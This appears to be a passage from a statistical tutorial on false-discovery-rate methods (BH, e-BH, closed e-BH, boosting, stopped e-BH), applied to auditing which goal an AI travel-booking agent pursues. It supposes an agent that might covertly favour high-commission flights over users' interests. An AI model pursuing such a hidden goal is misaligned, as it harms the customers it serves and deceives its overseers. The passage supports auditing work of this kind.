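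BH has the same guarantee under a form of positive dependence, which requires that a small p-value for a true null hypothesis never make large p-values for other hypotheses more likely. Candidate goals tested on the same behavior can easily violate this condition. Suppose every scene offers a cheap flight and an expensive one with a high commission. The lowest-fare goal gives the cheap flight a probability of 0.9, the highest-commission goal gives it 0.1, and q gives each flight 0.5. Each expensive choice multiplies the e-value against the lowest fare by 5 and that against the highest commission by 0.556. If the agent's goal is the lowest fare, an unlucky run of expensive choices strengthens the evidence against the true goal and weakens the evidence against the false one. P-values computed from the same choices also move in opposite directions.

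Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001 that, under any dependence between the p-values, the FDR of BH is at most αK₀/K multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. For K = 10, this factor is 2.93. Wang derives the factor by turning p-values into e-values. For e-BH to reject the same hypotheses as BH at α = 0.1, a p-value of at most 0.01 must be scored as 100, a p-value between 0.01 and 0.02 as 50, and so on down to 10 for a p-value between 0.09 and 0.10. A uniformly distributed p-value falls in each band with probability 0.01, so the expected score is 0.01 × (100 + 50 + 33.3 + … + 10) = 2.93. An e-value's expected value under the null hypothesis can be at most 1, so the scores are too large by a factor of 2.93, and the FDR bound increases by the same factor.

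The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure (BY) corrects for this by running BH at α/2.93, or 0.034. If the investigator applied BY to the reciprocals of her ten e-values, it would reject nothing. G1 would need an e-value of at least 293 to be rejected alone, and five goals would each need at least 58.6 to be rejected together. The correction is unnecessary here because e-BH controls the FDR without it. It's also unnecessary for BH on ordinary p-values if she knows that at most three of the ten null hypotheses can be true together, because the FDR is then at most 0.1 × 0.3 × 2.93 = 0.088, which is below α.

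### Correlated tests and Dobriban's counterexample

For about twenty years, statisticians believed that BH needed no correction for two-sided tests of normally distributed measurements, a very common setting, however the measurements were correlated. Simulations supported this belief, but nobody had proved it. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, July 2026) disproved it. Dobriban had asked GPT-5.6 Pro, an OpenAI model, to prove or disprove the conjecture. The model produced the disproof in about 90 minutes, and Dobriban then checked the argument.

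The counterexample adds a multiple of one random factor, Z, to every test statistic. The statistic moves in the same direction as Z in the 96 percent of tests where the null hypothesis is true, and in the opposite direction in the 4 percent where it is false. At α = 0.01, the FDR is above 0.0104 when the number of tests is large enough. In a simulation with 20,000 tests, Dobriban estimated the FDR at 0.01036. With 5,000 or 10,000 tests, the estimates were too close to 0.01 to show a violation.

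Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, traces the excess to rare, large values of Z. In 94 percent of cases, Z is below 1.5 and BH makes fewer errors than allowed. In the other 6 percent, the statistics for the true null hypotheses move away from zero while those for the false ones move toward it. BH then makes more false rejections and fewer correct ones, so a larger share of its rejections are false.

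The excess in Dobriban's example is small, but other correlations can produce a larger one. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, proves that at a nominal level of 0.1, the worst-case FDR is at least 0.121 for two-sided tests and 0.152 for one-sided tests. The ratio of the worst-case FDR to the nominal level grows without limit as the level approaches zero. In Lei's one-sided construction, the true null hypotheses are positively correlated with each other and negatively correlated with the false ones. Candidate goals can be correlated in the same way. If the agent pursues commissions, a run of cheap choices counts against G8, G9 and G10 together and in favor of the fare goals.

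These results concern normally distributed statistics, and Dobriban leaves open whether BH is safe with few tests, so they don't show that BH fails on a list of ten goals. BH performs well on average on many real data sets. Sun ran it at α = 0.1 on 1,000 data sets with the correlated noise of real gene measurements, where 90 percent of the null hypotheses were true. The mean FDP was 0.080, below the 0.09 predicted for independent tests. Sun suggests that the FDR would exceed α in gene data only if the directions of the real effects lined up with the correlations between genes. Such an alignment is to be expected with candidate goals, because one choice often supports one goal and counts against another.

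The FDP in a single investigation can also be far above its average. Across Sun's data sets, the FDP had a standard deviation of 0.128. In a leukemia study, BH at α = 0.1 selected 1,579 of 7,128 genes, and Sun estimates that 54 percent of these were false discoveries. e-BH also controls only the average FDP. When ten e-values come from one record of behavior, an unusual record can affect all of them.

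### When p-values reject more

The drawback of e-BH's freedom from assumptions is lower power. In the ten-scene example from the first section, the agent took the right-hand flight four times, which gave a p-value of 0.013 and an e-value of 18.4. On a list of ten goals, BH could reject that goal if it made at least two rejections in total, while BY would need at least four. E-BH would need at least six, because 18.4 is between 100/6 and 100/5. So a procedure based on p-values can have more power than e-BH even with BY's correction.

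Wang and Ramdas found a similar gap in simulations. In 1,000 independent tests with 800 true null hypotheses and α = 0.1, BH made 177 rejections on average, BY 101 and e-BH 97.5. About 8 percent of the BH rejections were false, compared with about 1 percent for BY and e-BH. E-BH does better against BY when the list is long and a large share of its null hypotheses are false. With 20,000 tests, half of them with false null hypotheses, e-BH made 6,426 rejections and BY 5,956. When only 5 percent of the null hypotheses were false, e-BH made 225 and BY 254.

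They also compared e-BH and BY on 496 cryptocurrencies, whose prices depend on each other in complicated ways. The null hypothesis for each coin was that its price had no expected growth. The e-value was the final wealth of a trader who started with $1 and kept half of it in the coin, and the p-value was the reciprocal of that trader's highest wealth. At the 10 percent level, e-BH picked out 60 coins and BY picked out 25. When the trader instead put everything into the coin and held it, e-BH picked out 13 and BY picked out 18, so how well the e-values are built can matter as much as the choice of procedure.

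A candidate goal gives a probability to every action, so the investigator can calculate the distribution of a test statistic under it. P-values are therefore a good choice if she fixes the number of scenes in advance and either trusts the dependence condition or accepts the BY correction. E-BH is more useful if she wants to stop when she has enough evidence, or if she expects to reject much of a long list.

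### The risk to a single true goal

A low FDR can coexist with a high chance of rejecting the agent's real goal, as the last section showed with 40 mutually exclusive goals. E-BH has a second guarantee that limits this risk. The number of rejections R is never more than K, so the cutoff K/(αR) is never below 1/α. For any goal g whose null hypothesis is true,

P(e-BH rejects g) ≤ P(E_g ≥ 1/α) ≤ α.

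In the running example, each true goal has at most a 10 percent chance of rejection, whatever happens to the other goals. The same bound holds for BH under any dependence, because BH never rejects a goal whose p-value is above α.

If no two goals can be true together, both e-BH and the uncorrected rule keep the family-wise error rate (FWER) at or below 0.1. The uncorrected rule also rejects G6, so the investigator has no reason to use e-BH. If three goals can be true together, the per-goal guarantee only limits the FWER of e-BH to 0.3.

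Raising α weakens the per-goal guarantee, even if the FDR stays low. Suppose the investigator knows that at most three of the ten null hypotheses are true. Since the FDR is at most αK₀/K, she could run e-BH at α = 1/3 and still keep the FDR at or below 0.1. The thresholds would fall to 30/k, and she would reject seven goals, including G7 with an e-value of only 6. But each true goal would have up to a one-in-three chance of rejection. If every true goal matters, she should keep α at 0.1 and accept fewer rejections.

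### Weights and selection

The investigator may want to make some goals easier to reject than others. Before she sees the evidence, she can give each goal a nonnegative weight w_g, with the weights adding up to K. She then multiplies each e-value by its goal's weight and runs e-BH on the products. The last line of the proof becomes FDR ≤ (α/K) Σ w_g, where the sum is over the true null hypotheses. This bound is still at most α.

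Suppose she thinks from the start that an agent is unlikely to favor tickets that are easy to cancel, and gives G6 a weight of 2 and every other goal a weight of 8/9. G6's weighted e-value is 28, and G5's falls from 22 to 19.6. The six largest weighted e-values are 160, 56.9, 35.6, 28, 27.6 and 19.6. The sixth is above 16.7, so she rejects G1 to G6.

The extra rejection comes with a weaker guarantee for G6, because the chance of wrongly rejecting a true goal g is now at most w_g·α, which is 0.2 for G6. If wrongly ruling out a commission motive would be especially harmful, she should give G8 a weight below 1. Choosing weights after seeing the e-values would invalidate the guarantee, because she could then give G6 the entire weight of 10, raise its e-value from 14 to 140 and reject it alone.

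Ignatiadis, Wang and Ramdas (2024), in *Asymptotic and compound e-values*, call numbers of this kind compound e-values. Each may have an expected value above 1, but the expected values for the true null hypotheses add up to at most K, which is all the e-BH proof requires. Ignatiadis et al. also prove that every procedure that controls the FDR is equivalent to e-BH applied to some set of compound e-values.

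An investigator can narrow the list after seeing the e-values, but she must still count the goals she drops. If she selects a subset S, Wang and Ramdas's method is to run e-BH on S at the reduced level α|S|/K. The threshold for the k-th largest e-value in S is then |S| divided by (α|S|/K)·k, which is K/(αk), the same as before. If she keeps only G1 to G6, the thresholds are still 100/k and she rejects five goals. If she wrongly treated these six as the original list, the thresholds would be 60/k and she would also reject G6. The guarantee at the reduced level holds for any selection method and any dependence among the e-values. Wang and Ramdas note that a similar guarantee for BH needs conditions on both the selection method and the dependence.

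The rule also restricts what she may report. To report only the rejections of G4 and G5, she would need an e-value of at least 50 for each, and both fall short. G5's e-value of 22 was enough only because she rejected four other goals with it. She can report G1 and G2 alone because their e-values are both above 50.

Any set of R rejections keeps the FDR guarantee if every e-value in the set is at least K/(αR). The investigator can therefore impose her own rules on which goals to reject. Suppose she wants to reject G5 and G6 only together. She can't reject all six goals, because G6's e-value is below 16.7, the threshold for six rejections. But she can reject G1 to G4, whose e-values are all above 25, the threshold for four.

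### Padding the list with absurd goals

Every easy rejection lowers the cutoff for the others. Suppose someone adds the 30 absurd goals from the last section to the ten, and the behavior gives each an e-value of 1,000. With 40 goals, the threshold for the kth largest e-value is 400/k. G6's e-value of 14 is the 36th largest, so its threshold is 11.1. The cutoff falls from 20 to 11.1, and the investigator now rejects G6 although the evidence against it hasn't changed.

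Adding four absurd goals would have been enough to reject G6. The list would have 14 goals, and the threshold for the tenth largest e-value would be 140/10 = 14, exactly G6's e-value. Adding more absurd goals moves the cutoff toward 10, the threshold for a single test, but never below it, so the per-goal guarantee limits the damage. The FDR guarantee gives no such protection, because if G6 is the agent's real goal and the other 35 rejections are correct, the FDP is only 1/36.

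Padding can also protect goals from rejection. If someone adds ten goals that resemble G10 and all have e-values below 10, the thresholds double to 200/k. G1, whose e-value is 180, would then need an e-value of 200 to be rejected alone, and five goals would each need 40 to be rejected together. The investigator would reject nothing.

A reader can detect either kind of padding by running e-BH again on only the goals that were plausible before the test. Without the 30 absurd goals, G6 is no longer rejected, which shows that its rejection depended on them. This check requires the full list and all the e-values, so the investigator should publish both, along with the date she fixed the list. A cutoff just above 1/α is a warning sign, especially if many e-values are far above it.

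### When the e-values are inexact

Suppose a goal's rule for acting is slightly wrong, so that the expected value of its e-value under a true null hypothesis can be as high as 1 + ε instead of at most 1. Line 5 of the proof then gives FDR ≤ α(1 + ε)K₀/K. Wang and Ramdas point out that the FDR bound grows only in proportion to the error in the e-values, and say they know of no equally simple result for BH. If the investigator knows ε, she can divide each e-value by 1 + ε to recover the original guarantee, as Ignatiadis and colleagues note.

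Small errors in the factors compound when an e-value is a product over many scenes. If each factor has an expected value of 1.01 given the earlier choices, the product over 200 scenes has an expected value of 1.01²⁰⁰, or about 7.3. If all ten null hypotheses are true, the FDR bound then rises from 0.1 to 0.73. The limit on the chance of rejecting any given true goal rises by the same amount.

An excess of 1 percent can come from a very small mistake. In the two-flight test of the lowest-fare goal from the first section, with q = 0.5, the expected factor is 1 + 4.44d if the agent chooses the left flight with probability 0.9 − d. This factor reaches 1.01 at d = 0.00225, when the agent takes the left flight 89.8 percent of the time instead of 90. In the Boltzmann rule, that means a β only about 1 percent lower than she assumed. The expected factor is less sensitive to the mistake when q is closer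 to the goal's predictions. If q gives the left flight 0.8, the same mistake adds 0.25 percent per scene and multiplies the expected value by 1.65 over 200 scenes.

The bound can grow much faster than the actual error rate. With q = 0.5, the agent would need to take the right-hand flight 55 times in 200 scenes for the e-value to reach 10, and it would normally take that flight about 20 times. A larger error in the predicted rate is more dangerous. If the agent does want the lowest fare but takes the left flight only 85 percent of the time, an e-value with a well-chosen q typically reaches 10 in about 190 scenes. The investigator would be right to reject the 90 percent prediction but wrong to conclude that the agent doesn't pursue low fares. Testing the objective at several values of β guards against this mistake.

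Rare failures are less harmful than an error in every scene. Ignatiadis and colleagues also consider e-values that may be wrong by any amount with probability δ. Suppose a logging fault affects 1 percent of investigations and can make the e-value arbitrarily large. The e-value's expected value may then be infinite, but the chance of rejecting a true goal rises only from 0.10 to at most 0.11.

The investigator can look for inexact e-values by averaging the factors from single scenes, since the average for a true goal should be close to 1. Testing a scripted agent that draws its choices from the goal's probabilities will expose programming errors, such as a q that uses the current choice. This test can't reveal a wrong rule for acting, because the agent is programmed to follow that rule. To check the rule, she needs a trained system whose goal she already knows. With q = 0.5, the factors vary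 so much that she would need about 70,000 scenes to distinguish an average of 1.01 from 1 by two standard errors.

A more practical check is how inflated the e-values could be before she loses rejections. If she divides all ten e-values by the same number, she keeps all five rejections up to 1.1, four up to 1.24, two up to 1.28, one up to 1.8, and none beyond that. Over 200 scenes, inflation by a factor of 1.8 corresponds to an excess of about 0.3 percent per scene. If she can't rule out an error of that size in the rule for acting, she should use fewer scenes, choose a more cautious q, or wait for larger e-values before rejecting any goal.

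## Rejecting more goals at the same false discovery rate

At α = 0.1, e-BH keeps the false discovery rate at or below 10 percent, but the actual rate is usually far lower. In Wang and Ramdas's simulation of 1,000 independent tests, only about 1 percent of its rejections were false. Lee and Ren (*Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration*, 2024) trace much of this gap to Markov's inequality. When e-BH uses a cutoff of t, the proof of its guarantee counts a true goal with e-value E as E/t of a rejection, whether or not E reaches t. This count always matches the actual number of rejections, 0 or 1, only if E is always either 0 or t.

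The ten-scene test of the lowest-fare goal, with q = 0.5, uses only about 3 percent of the error rate it is allowed. At a cutoff of 20, Markov's inequality allows a 5 percent chance of rejecting the goal if it is true. But the e-value reaches 20 only if the agent takes the right-hand flight at least five times, which an agent with this goal does in 0.16 percent of runs. If only K₀ of the K null hypotheses are true, e-BH's bound is αK₀/K rather than α, which leaves even more of the allowed error rate unused.

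### Boosting with a known null distribution

With ten goals and α = 0.1, e-BH compares e-values with only ten thresholds: 100, 50, 33.3 and so on down to 10. An e-value of 90 has the same effect as one of 50, and an e-value of 9 has the same effect as 0. The investigator can therefore round every e-value down to the nearest threshold, or to 0 if it is below 10, without changing the rejections. Rounding lowers the expected value under the null hypothesis, and Wang and Ramdas's boosting method uses the room this creates. It multiplies the e-value by the largest factor b ≥ 1 for which

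𝔼_g[T(b·E_g)] ≤ 1,

where T is the rounding. The rounded product is still an e-value, so the e-BH proof applies under any dependence.

In the ten-scene test, rounding lowers the expected value from 1 to 0.35, so b can be as large as 4.89. This raises the e-value for four right-hand flights from 18.4 to about 90. e-BH can then reject this goal if it rejects two goals in total, instead of the six needed without boosting. BH also needs two, but it relies on an assumption about dependence that e-BH doesn't need. In an example from Lee and Ren, where p is a uniformly distributed p-value and the e-value is 1/(2√p), b is √(2/α), or about 4.5 at α = 0.1.

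To calculate b, the investigator must know the e-value's distribution under the goal. A candidate goal determines this distribution if she fixes the scenes and the rule for choosing q in advance. If she may stop early, the calculation must include her stopping rule.

Boosting also makes the method less tolerant of errors in the assumed rule for how an agent acts. Suppose an agent with the lowest-fare goal takes the left flight 85 percent of the time instead of 90. The rounded e-value then has an expected value of 1.7 without boosting and 3.0 with it.

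### Conditional calibration

Boosting looks at each e-value separately, so it has to allow for every cutoff that e-BH might use. Lee and Ren's method, conditional calibration, also takes account of how many other goals e-BH is likely to reject. For each goal g, it needs a statistic that makes the joint distribution of all the e-values known if g's null hypothesis is true. When the investigator tests every goal on one record of behavior, she doesn't need to look for such a statistic, because p_g already gives the probability of every possible record. She can proceed as follows:

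1. Simulate many records of an agent that follows g, and run e-BH on the ten e-values from each. Let r be the number of goals it rejects, counting g even if e-BH keeps it.
2. Find the largest multiplier c for which the average of 1{c·E_g ≥ K/(αr)}/r is at most α/K, which is g's share of the FDR allowance.
3. On the real record, compute r in the same way. Replace g's e-value with K/(αr) if c·E_g reaches that number, and with 0 otherwise.

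After doing this for every goal, she runs e-BH on the new e-values at the same α.

Suppose simulated lowest-fare agents behave so distinctively that e-BH rejects the other nine goals every time. The lowest-fare goal would then be the tenth rejection, and rejecting it wrongly would add 1/10 to the false discovery proportion. The goal's share of the allowance is 0.1/10 = 0.01, so the method can reject it in up to 10 percent of the simulated runs. Three or more right-hand flights occur in 7 percent of those runs. The investigator can therefore reject the goal after three such choices, when its original e-value is only 2.0, whereas boosting would still need four.

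Lee and Ren prove that the new e-values are valid and that e-BH rejects at least as many hypotheses with them as before. In their simulations, which include tests of normal means and outlier detection, the new e-values had more power in every setting, and generally more than boosting gives. The method takes more computation, because the investigator has to simulate many records for each goal. She also needs a correct rule for acting. If some goals make predictions for only part of the scenes, p_g no longer determines the whole record, and she needs a suitable statistic after all.

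Both methods keep e-BH's per-goal guarantee, because the new e-values (rounded, in the case of boosting) are valid.

### Randomization

In 2023, Xu and Ramdas proposed rounding e-values at random to recover some of the lost power. In the running example, G6 has an e-value of 14 and needs 16.7 to become the sixth rejection. The investigator can round the 14 up to 16.7 with probability 0.84 and down to 0 otherwise. The average is still 14, so the result is still an e-value, even though she chose 16.7 after seeing the data. E-BH then rejects G6 with probability 0.84 and rejects G1 to G5 in either case.

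This method needs no knowledge of distributions or dependence and keeps the per-goal guarantee, but two investigators with the same record can reach different conclusions about G6. An investigator who secretly draws again after a failure raises her chance of rejection to 0.97 and loses the guarantee. Investigators should therefore commit to a single draw from a source that others can check.

### Closed e-BH

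Closed e-BH rejects more than e-BH without extra information or random draws. Xu, Solari and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, extend the idea of closed testing from the family-wise error rate to the FDR. The investigator may reject a set of goals R if every nonempty subset S of the full list satisfies

mean e-value of S ≥ |S ∩ R| / (α|R|).

The fraction |S ∩ R|/|R| would be the false discovery proportion (FDP) if S were exactly the set of true null hypotheses. One of the subsets is N, the actual set of true null hypotheses, so the FDP is at most α times the mean e-value of N. That mean has an expected value of at most 1, so the false discovery rate is at most α, however the e-values depend on each other.

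Suppose an investigator tests two goals at α = 0.05 and gets e-values of 30 and 12. E-BH rejects neither, because it requires an e-value of at least 40 to reject one goal or two e-values of at least 20 to reject both. Closed e-BH can reject both, because it requires only that each e-value be at least 1/(0.05 × 2) = 10 and that their mean, which is 21 here, be at least 20.

Any set that e-BH rejects also satisfies the new condition. Closed e-BH can reject more because, for subsets smaller than the whole list, e-BH requires more evidence than is needed to control the FDR. In an extreme case, with α = 0.1 and ten goals whose e-values are 19, 17, 15 and so on down to 1, e-BH rejects none and closed e-BH rejects all ten.

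In the running example, closed e-BH rejects G1 to G7. There are 1,023 nonempty subsets S, but for each combination of the number of rejected goals and the number of kept goals in S, the investigator only has to check the subset with the smallest e-values. For seven rejections, that leaves 28 subsets. The table gives the subset that comes closest to failing, or fails by the most, relative to its required mean.

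| Goals to reject | Tightest subset | Mean e-value | Required mean | Condition met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 to G7 | G7, G8, G9, G10 | 2.28 | 1.43 | yes |
| G1 to G8 | G8, G9, G10 | 1.03 | 1.25 | no |
| G1 to G9 | G8, G9, G10 | 1.03 | 2.22 | no |
| G1 to G10 | G9, G10 | 0.55 | 2.00 | no |

Several sets usually satisfy the condition, and the investigator may choose among them after seeing all the evidence, because the bound on the FDP holds for all of them at once. She can report G4 and G5 alone, which e-BH did not allow. The subset that comes closest to violating the condition consists of those two goals and G7 through G10, and its mean e-value is 10.35, just above the required 10.

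Xu and colleagues prove that an investigator who rejects every goal that qualifies as a set by itself also controls the family-wise error rate. In the running example these goals are G1 and G2, the same two that closed testing rejected. She can report these two as firm rejections and the larger set as provisional.

Closed e-BH can also reject a goal partly because of evidence against another goal that it does not reject. With two goals at α = 0.1 and e-values of 18 and 0, it rejects nothing because the mean is 9, below the threshold of 1/α = 10. If the second e-value rises to 2, the mean reaches 10 and closed e-BH rejects the first goal.

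Xu and colleagues compared e-BH with closed e-BH on 426 cryptocurrencies. When a trader kept half of the wealth in the coin, e-BH rejected 42 hypotheses at α = 0.05 and closed e-BH rejected 62. At α = 0.2, the counts were 83 and 140. The largest relative increase in rejections was for the buy-and-hold strategy at α = 0.2, from 18 to 68.

Closed e-BH can be improved only a little without further assumptions. Sun and Wang (2026) prove in *Admissibility and Complete Classes for False Discovery Rate Control with E-values* that no procedure valid for all e-values can offer every rejection set that closed e-BH offers and sometimes offer additional ones. An investigator who knows the null distributions can still apply boosting to the subset means, and one who accepts a random draw can apply random rounding to them.

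### Compound e-values and a faster method

E-BH also works with compound e-values, whose expected values need only add up to at most K over the true null hypotheses. They let an investigator move evidence from a goal with more than enough to one with too little. In the two-goal example, she can replace 30 and 12 with 21 and 21, and e-BH then rejects both goals at α = 0.05. The transfer is valid because the total is still 42 and neither new value is more than twice the goal's original e-value. The expected values for the true null hypotheses therefore add up to at most 2, whether one or both are true.

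*Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) uses compound e-values built from donations of this general kind. Its donation e-BH procedure is strictly more powerful than e-BH. For m hypotheses, the procedure's running time grows in proportion to m log m, compared with m² log m for closed e-BH. The speed difference is irrelevant for ten goals but can matter when a laboratory tests thousands of combinations of goals and models.

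### The loss of the per-goal guarantee

Closed e-BH rejected G7 with an e-value of 6, although a single test at α = 0.1 requires 10. If S contains only one rejected goal g, the condition becomes E_g ≥ 1/(α|R|). Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2025), in *Bringing closure to FDR control*, present this low threshold as part of the explanation for the method's power. It also removes the protection that e-BH gives to each true goal. The number of rejections can be as large as K, so for a true goal g the condition implies only that

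P(closed e-BH rejects g) ≤ P(E_g ≥ 1/(αK)) ≤ αK.

With ten goals and α = 0.1, αK is 1, which is no limit at all.

In the worst case, exactly one of the ten goals is true and the evidence against the other nine is overwhelming. Closed e-BH then also rejects the true goal whenever that goal's e-value is at least 1, its value before the first scene. This rules out the agent's only goal, even though the false discovery proportion is 1/10, exactly what the FDR limit allows.

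How often this happens depends on q. In the ten-scene test with q = 0.5, an agent that follows the lowest-fare goal produces an e-value of at least 10 in 1.3 percent of runs and at least 1 in 7 percent. A more cautious q, which gives the left flight 0.8, makes false rejections rarer at a threshold of 10 but more common at a threshold of 1. The e-value then reaches 10 in 0.2 percent of runs and 1 in 26 percent.

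The problem gets worse when the investigator knows that the goals exclude each other. Xu and colleagues show that she may skip any subset that can't be the set of true null hypotheses. If only one goal can be true, only the single-goal subsets remain, and she may reject any set R in which every e-value is at least 1/(α|R|). In the running example she could then reject eight goals, two more than the uncorrected rule rejects. The eight include G8 (the highest commission), whose e-value is 2. The extra rejections add to the risk she most wants to avoid, because any false rejection here rules out the agent's only goal.

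Padding is also more dangerous with closed e-BH. If someone adds the 30 absurd goals from the last section, e-BH still rejects no goal with an e-value below 10, but closed e-BH rejects all 40 goals. It even rejects G10, whose e-value of 0.3 means that the behavior fits G10 better than it fits q.

The investigator can restore the per-goal guarantee by choosing the largest set that closed e-BH allows in which every e-value is at least 1/α. In the running example, this set is G1 to G6. The FDR stays at or below 0.1 because she is still choosing among valid sets, and each true goal has at most a 10 percent chance of being rejected. She never rejects fewer goals than with e-BH, since e-BH's set always meets both requirements. In this example, she rejects G6, which e-BH does not, but no longer rejects G7, which closed e-BH alone would.

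Dropping the floor makes sense only if true null hypotheses may form a much larger share of the list than α, and if someone will test the rejected goals again. If half the partial goals on a list are true, rejecting the whole list gives an FDP of 0.5, so at α = 0.1 a valid procedure can do this in at most a fifth of investigations. But if only 50 of a laboratory's 500 null hypotheses are true, rejecting all of them gives an FDP of 0.1, so the FDR limit would allow the laboratory to reject every true goal in every investigation.

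### Improving BH and BY

The same approach improves procedures for p-values. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (Goeman, 2026) constructs closed BH, which never rejects fewer hypotheses than the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH). Closed BH is valid under the positive dependence assumed in BH's classical proof, and under a weaker condition. On a data set of 4,919 hypotheses at α = 0.1, BH rejected 1,728 and closed BH rejected 1,856. On a data set of 34 hypotheses, BH rejected 12 and closed BH rejected 15.

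Closed BH has the same weakness as closed e-BH. Goeman gives an example with seven hypotheses in which BH rejects two and an improved procedure of the same family rejects six. The largest p-value among the six is 1.875α, or 0.19 at α = 0.1. Candidate goals tested on one record can also violate the positive-dependence condition.

Closed BY, which Xu and colleagues propose for p-values under any dependence, is safer because it never rejects a hypothesis whose p-value is above α. The chance that it rejects any given true hypothesis is therefore at most α. At α = 0.1, it raised the number of rejections from 8 to 11 on the same set of 34 hypotheses, and from 225 to 275 on a set of 4,289.

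### Choosing among the methods

If at most one goal can be true, the investigator should use the uncorrected rule instead of any of these methods.

If several goals can be true and she wants to control the FDR, her choice depends on how far she trusts the rule for acting. If she trusts it and has fixed the scenes in advance, boosting takes little computation and can make a large difference. Conditional calibration is worth the extra computation if she can simulate agents with each goal and expects to reject most of the list. If she doubts the rule, or wants to stop without specifying how, closed e-BH with a floor of 1/α is the better default. It still needs valid e-values, but it keeps the slack that protects her against small errors in them.

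Donation e-BH suits lists of goals too long for closed e-BH, but its rejections are provisional unless the analyst has checked that the per-goal guarantee holds. Compound e-values limit only the sum of the expected e-values of the true goals, so the expected e-value of one true goal can be far above 1. Randomization is hard to defend when a regulator or developer will act on the result, because whether a goal is rejected may depend on the random draw.

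She should choose the method and decide whether to use a floor before she computes the e-values. If she tries several methods and reports the one with the most rejections, the methods' individual FDR guarantees no longer apply to the result.

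## Applying e-BH while behavior is still being collected

So far the investigator has run e-BH once, on a finished record. She can also run it after every scene and stop when she has seen enough. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, call this stopped e-BH. After each scene she takes three steps:

1. Multiply each goal's e-process by its factor for the new choice.
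2. Run e-BH at level α on the ten current values.
3. Stop and report the rejected goals, or run another scene.

She may stop because five goals have been ruled out, because the budget has run out, or for any other reason based on what she knows so far. An e-process evaluated at a stopping time is an e-value, so she has ten e-values when she stops. The e-BH proof applies to them, so the false discovery rate (FDR) of the list of rejected goals she reports is at most αK₀/K. Each true goal also has at most a 10 percent chance of being on that list.

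This argument requires each e-process to stay valid even when the decision to stop uses the evidence about every goal. A rule such as "stop when five goals have been rejected" depends on the evidence about all ten goals, because e-BH compares their e-values with each other. An e-process built from one goal's data alone may not stay valid under such a rule.

### How information leaks between batteries

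A filtration is the record of what the investigator knows at each moment. The local filtration for a goal contains only the data she uses to test that goal, and the global filtration contains the data on all goals. Wang and Ramdas state their original e-BH result for e-values without mentioning filtrations, so the difference between local and global filtrations is easy to miss.

Suppose she runs two test batteries side by side. Battery A tests a goal under which the agent is indifferent between the two flights offered and chooses each with probability 0.5. Her q gives the left flight probability 0.75, so a left choice multiplies the e-process by 1.5 and a right choice multiplies it by 0.5. Battery B runs the same scenes, one scene ahead of A, and the server stores the agent's answers and replays them when a scene comes up again. After the first round, she has seen the answers to scene 1 in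 A and scene 2 in B, so she already knows how the agent will answer scene 2 in A. She runs that scene in A only if the answer is left.

| Scene 1, seen in A | Scene 2, seen in B | Decision for A | E-value at the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | run scene 2 | 2.25 |
| left | right | stop | 1.5 |
| right | left | run scene 2 | 0.75 |
| right | right | stop | 0.5 |

If the goal is true, the four rows are equally likely and the average is 1.25, so the number in the last column is not an e-value. The arithmetic comes from a coin-tossing example by Wang and colleagues. If she keeps going and stops just before the first right-hand choice after scene 1, the average rises to 2. Someone who read only A's log could not choose when to stop in this way, and the e-process is valid for that person.

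The damage is limited because Ville's inequality covers the whole path of A's e-process. The chance that its value at the stop is 10 or more is still at most 0.1, so the per-goal guarantee still holds. The reciprocal of that value is also still a valid p-value, so e-BH amounts to BH on p-values with unknown dependence, as Wang and colleagues point out. For ten goals, the FDR bound rises from 0.1 to 0.293, using the factor of 2.93 given in the section on fixed lists.

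### When separate batteries are safe

Wang and colleagues show that every local e-process is also a global one if, given the current scene, the agent's response is independent of all earlier scenes and responses in every battery. This is because each factor then has the same expected value whether the investigator has read one log or all of them.

The condition allows responses in the same round to depend on each other in any way, so replayed answers are not a problem if A and B run the same scene at the same time. It also allows the investigator to choose scenes based on earlier results and to look at the next scene, but not the next response, before deciding whether to stop.

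A model with fixed weights, queried in a fresh context each time, meets the condition if the random sampling in each call is independent of earlier calls. Stored answers violate the condition, as in the example above, and sharing a random seed across calls can too. Both are faults in the test setup that she can check for before she starts.

An agent with memory is harder to handle. Suppose the agent wants the lowest fare and its memory spans both batteries. In A, it takes the cheap left flight 99 percent of the time after a smooth booking in B, but 81 percent of the time after a complaint there. If smooth bookings and complaints are equally common, it takes the left flight in 90 percent of A's scenes, as the goal predicts. With q = 0.5, the expected factor in A is 0.60 after a smooth booking and 1.40 after a complaint. These average to 1, but an investigator who reads B's log and runs A's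 scenes only after complaints gets an expected factor of 1.40 every time.

She can fix this by including the memory's contents in the scene. The response then depends on the past only through the scene, but the goal must now specify a probability for each combination of flights and memory. A goal that assigns 0.9 regardless of what the agent remembers is false for this agent, even though the agent wants the lowest fare.

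The company may also update the model between sessions. If it trains the model on the model's own earlier bookings, those bookings affect later responses through the weights. The investigator could count the model version as part of the scene, but the null hypothesis would then claim that every version follows the same goal. Retraining may change the goal. If only the first version pursued commissions, she could correctly reject the claim that every version did, then wrongly conclude that none did. It's better to start a new e-process at 1 for each goal and version, so ten goals and two versions make 20 null hypotheses.

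### One record for all the goals

In the running example, all ten e-processes come from a single record, so there is only one filtration. If each null hypothesis gives the probability of the next action conditional on everything in that record, each factor has an expected value of 1, whatever has happened before. Each product is therefore an e-process for every stopping rule that uses the record. The investigator doesn't need the condition on responses, and the agent may remember or learn from earlier scenes, as long as the goal's predictions account for this.

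The record has to include everything the investigator reacts to. *Dynamic e-closure for online hypotheses with any-time-valid evidence* (De Heide, 2026) makes the same point about drug trials in which several treatments share one control group. The evidence in such a trial must be valid for the information that the monitoring committee uses to decide when to stop. For a travel agent, the extra information might be a plan that the agent writes before each booking. An investigator who reads the plan for scene 40 and then decides to stop at scene 39 is using information that is not included in the goal's predictions for scene 40. She should either wait until the booking is in the record or let p_g depend on the plan.

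### Why a rejected goal can return

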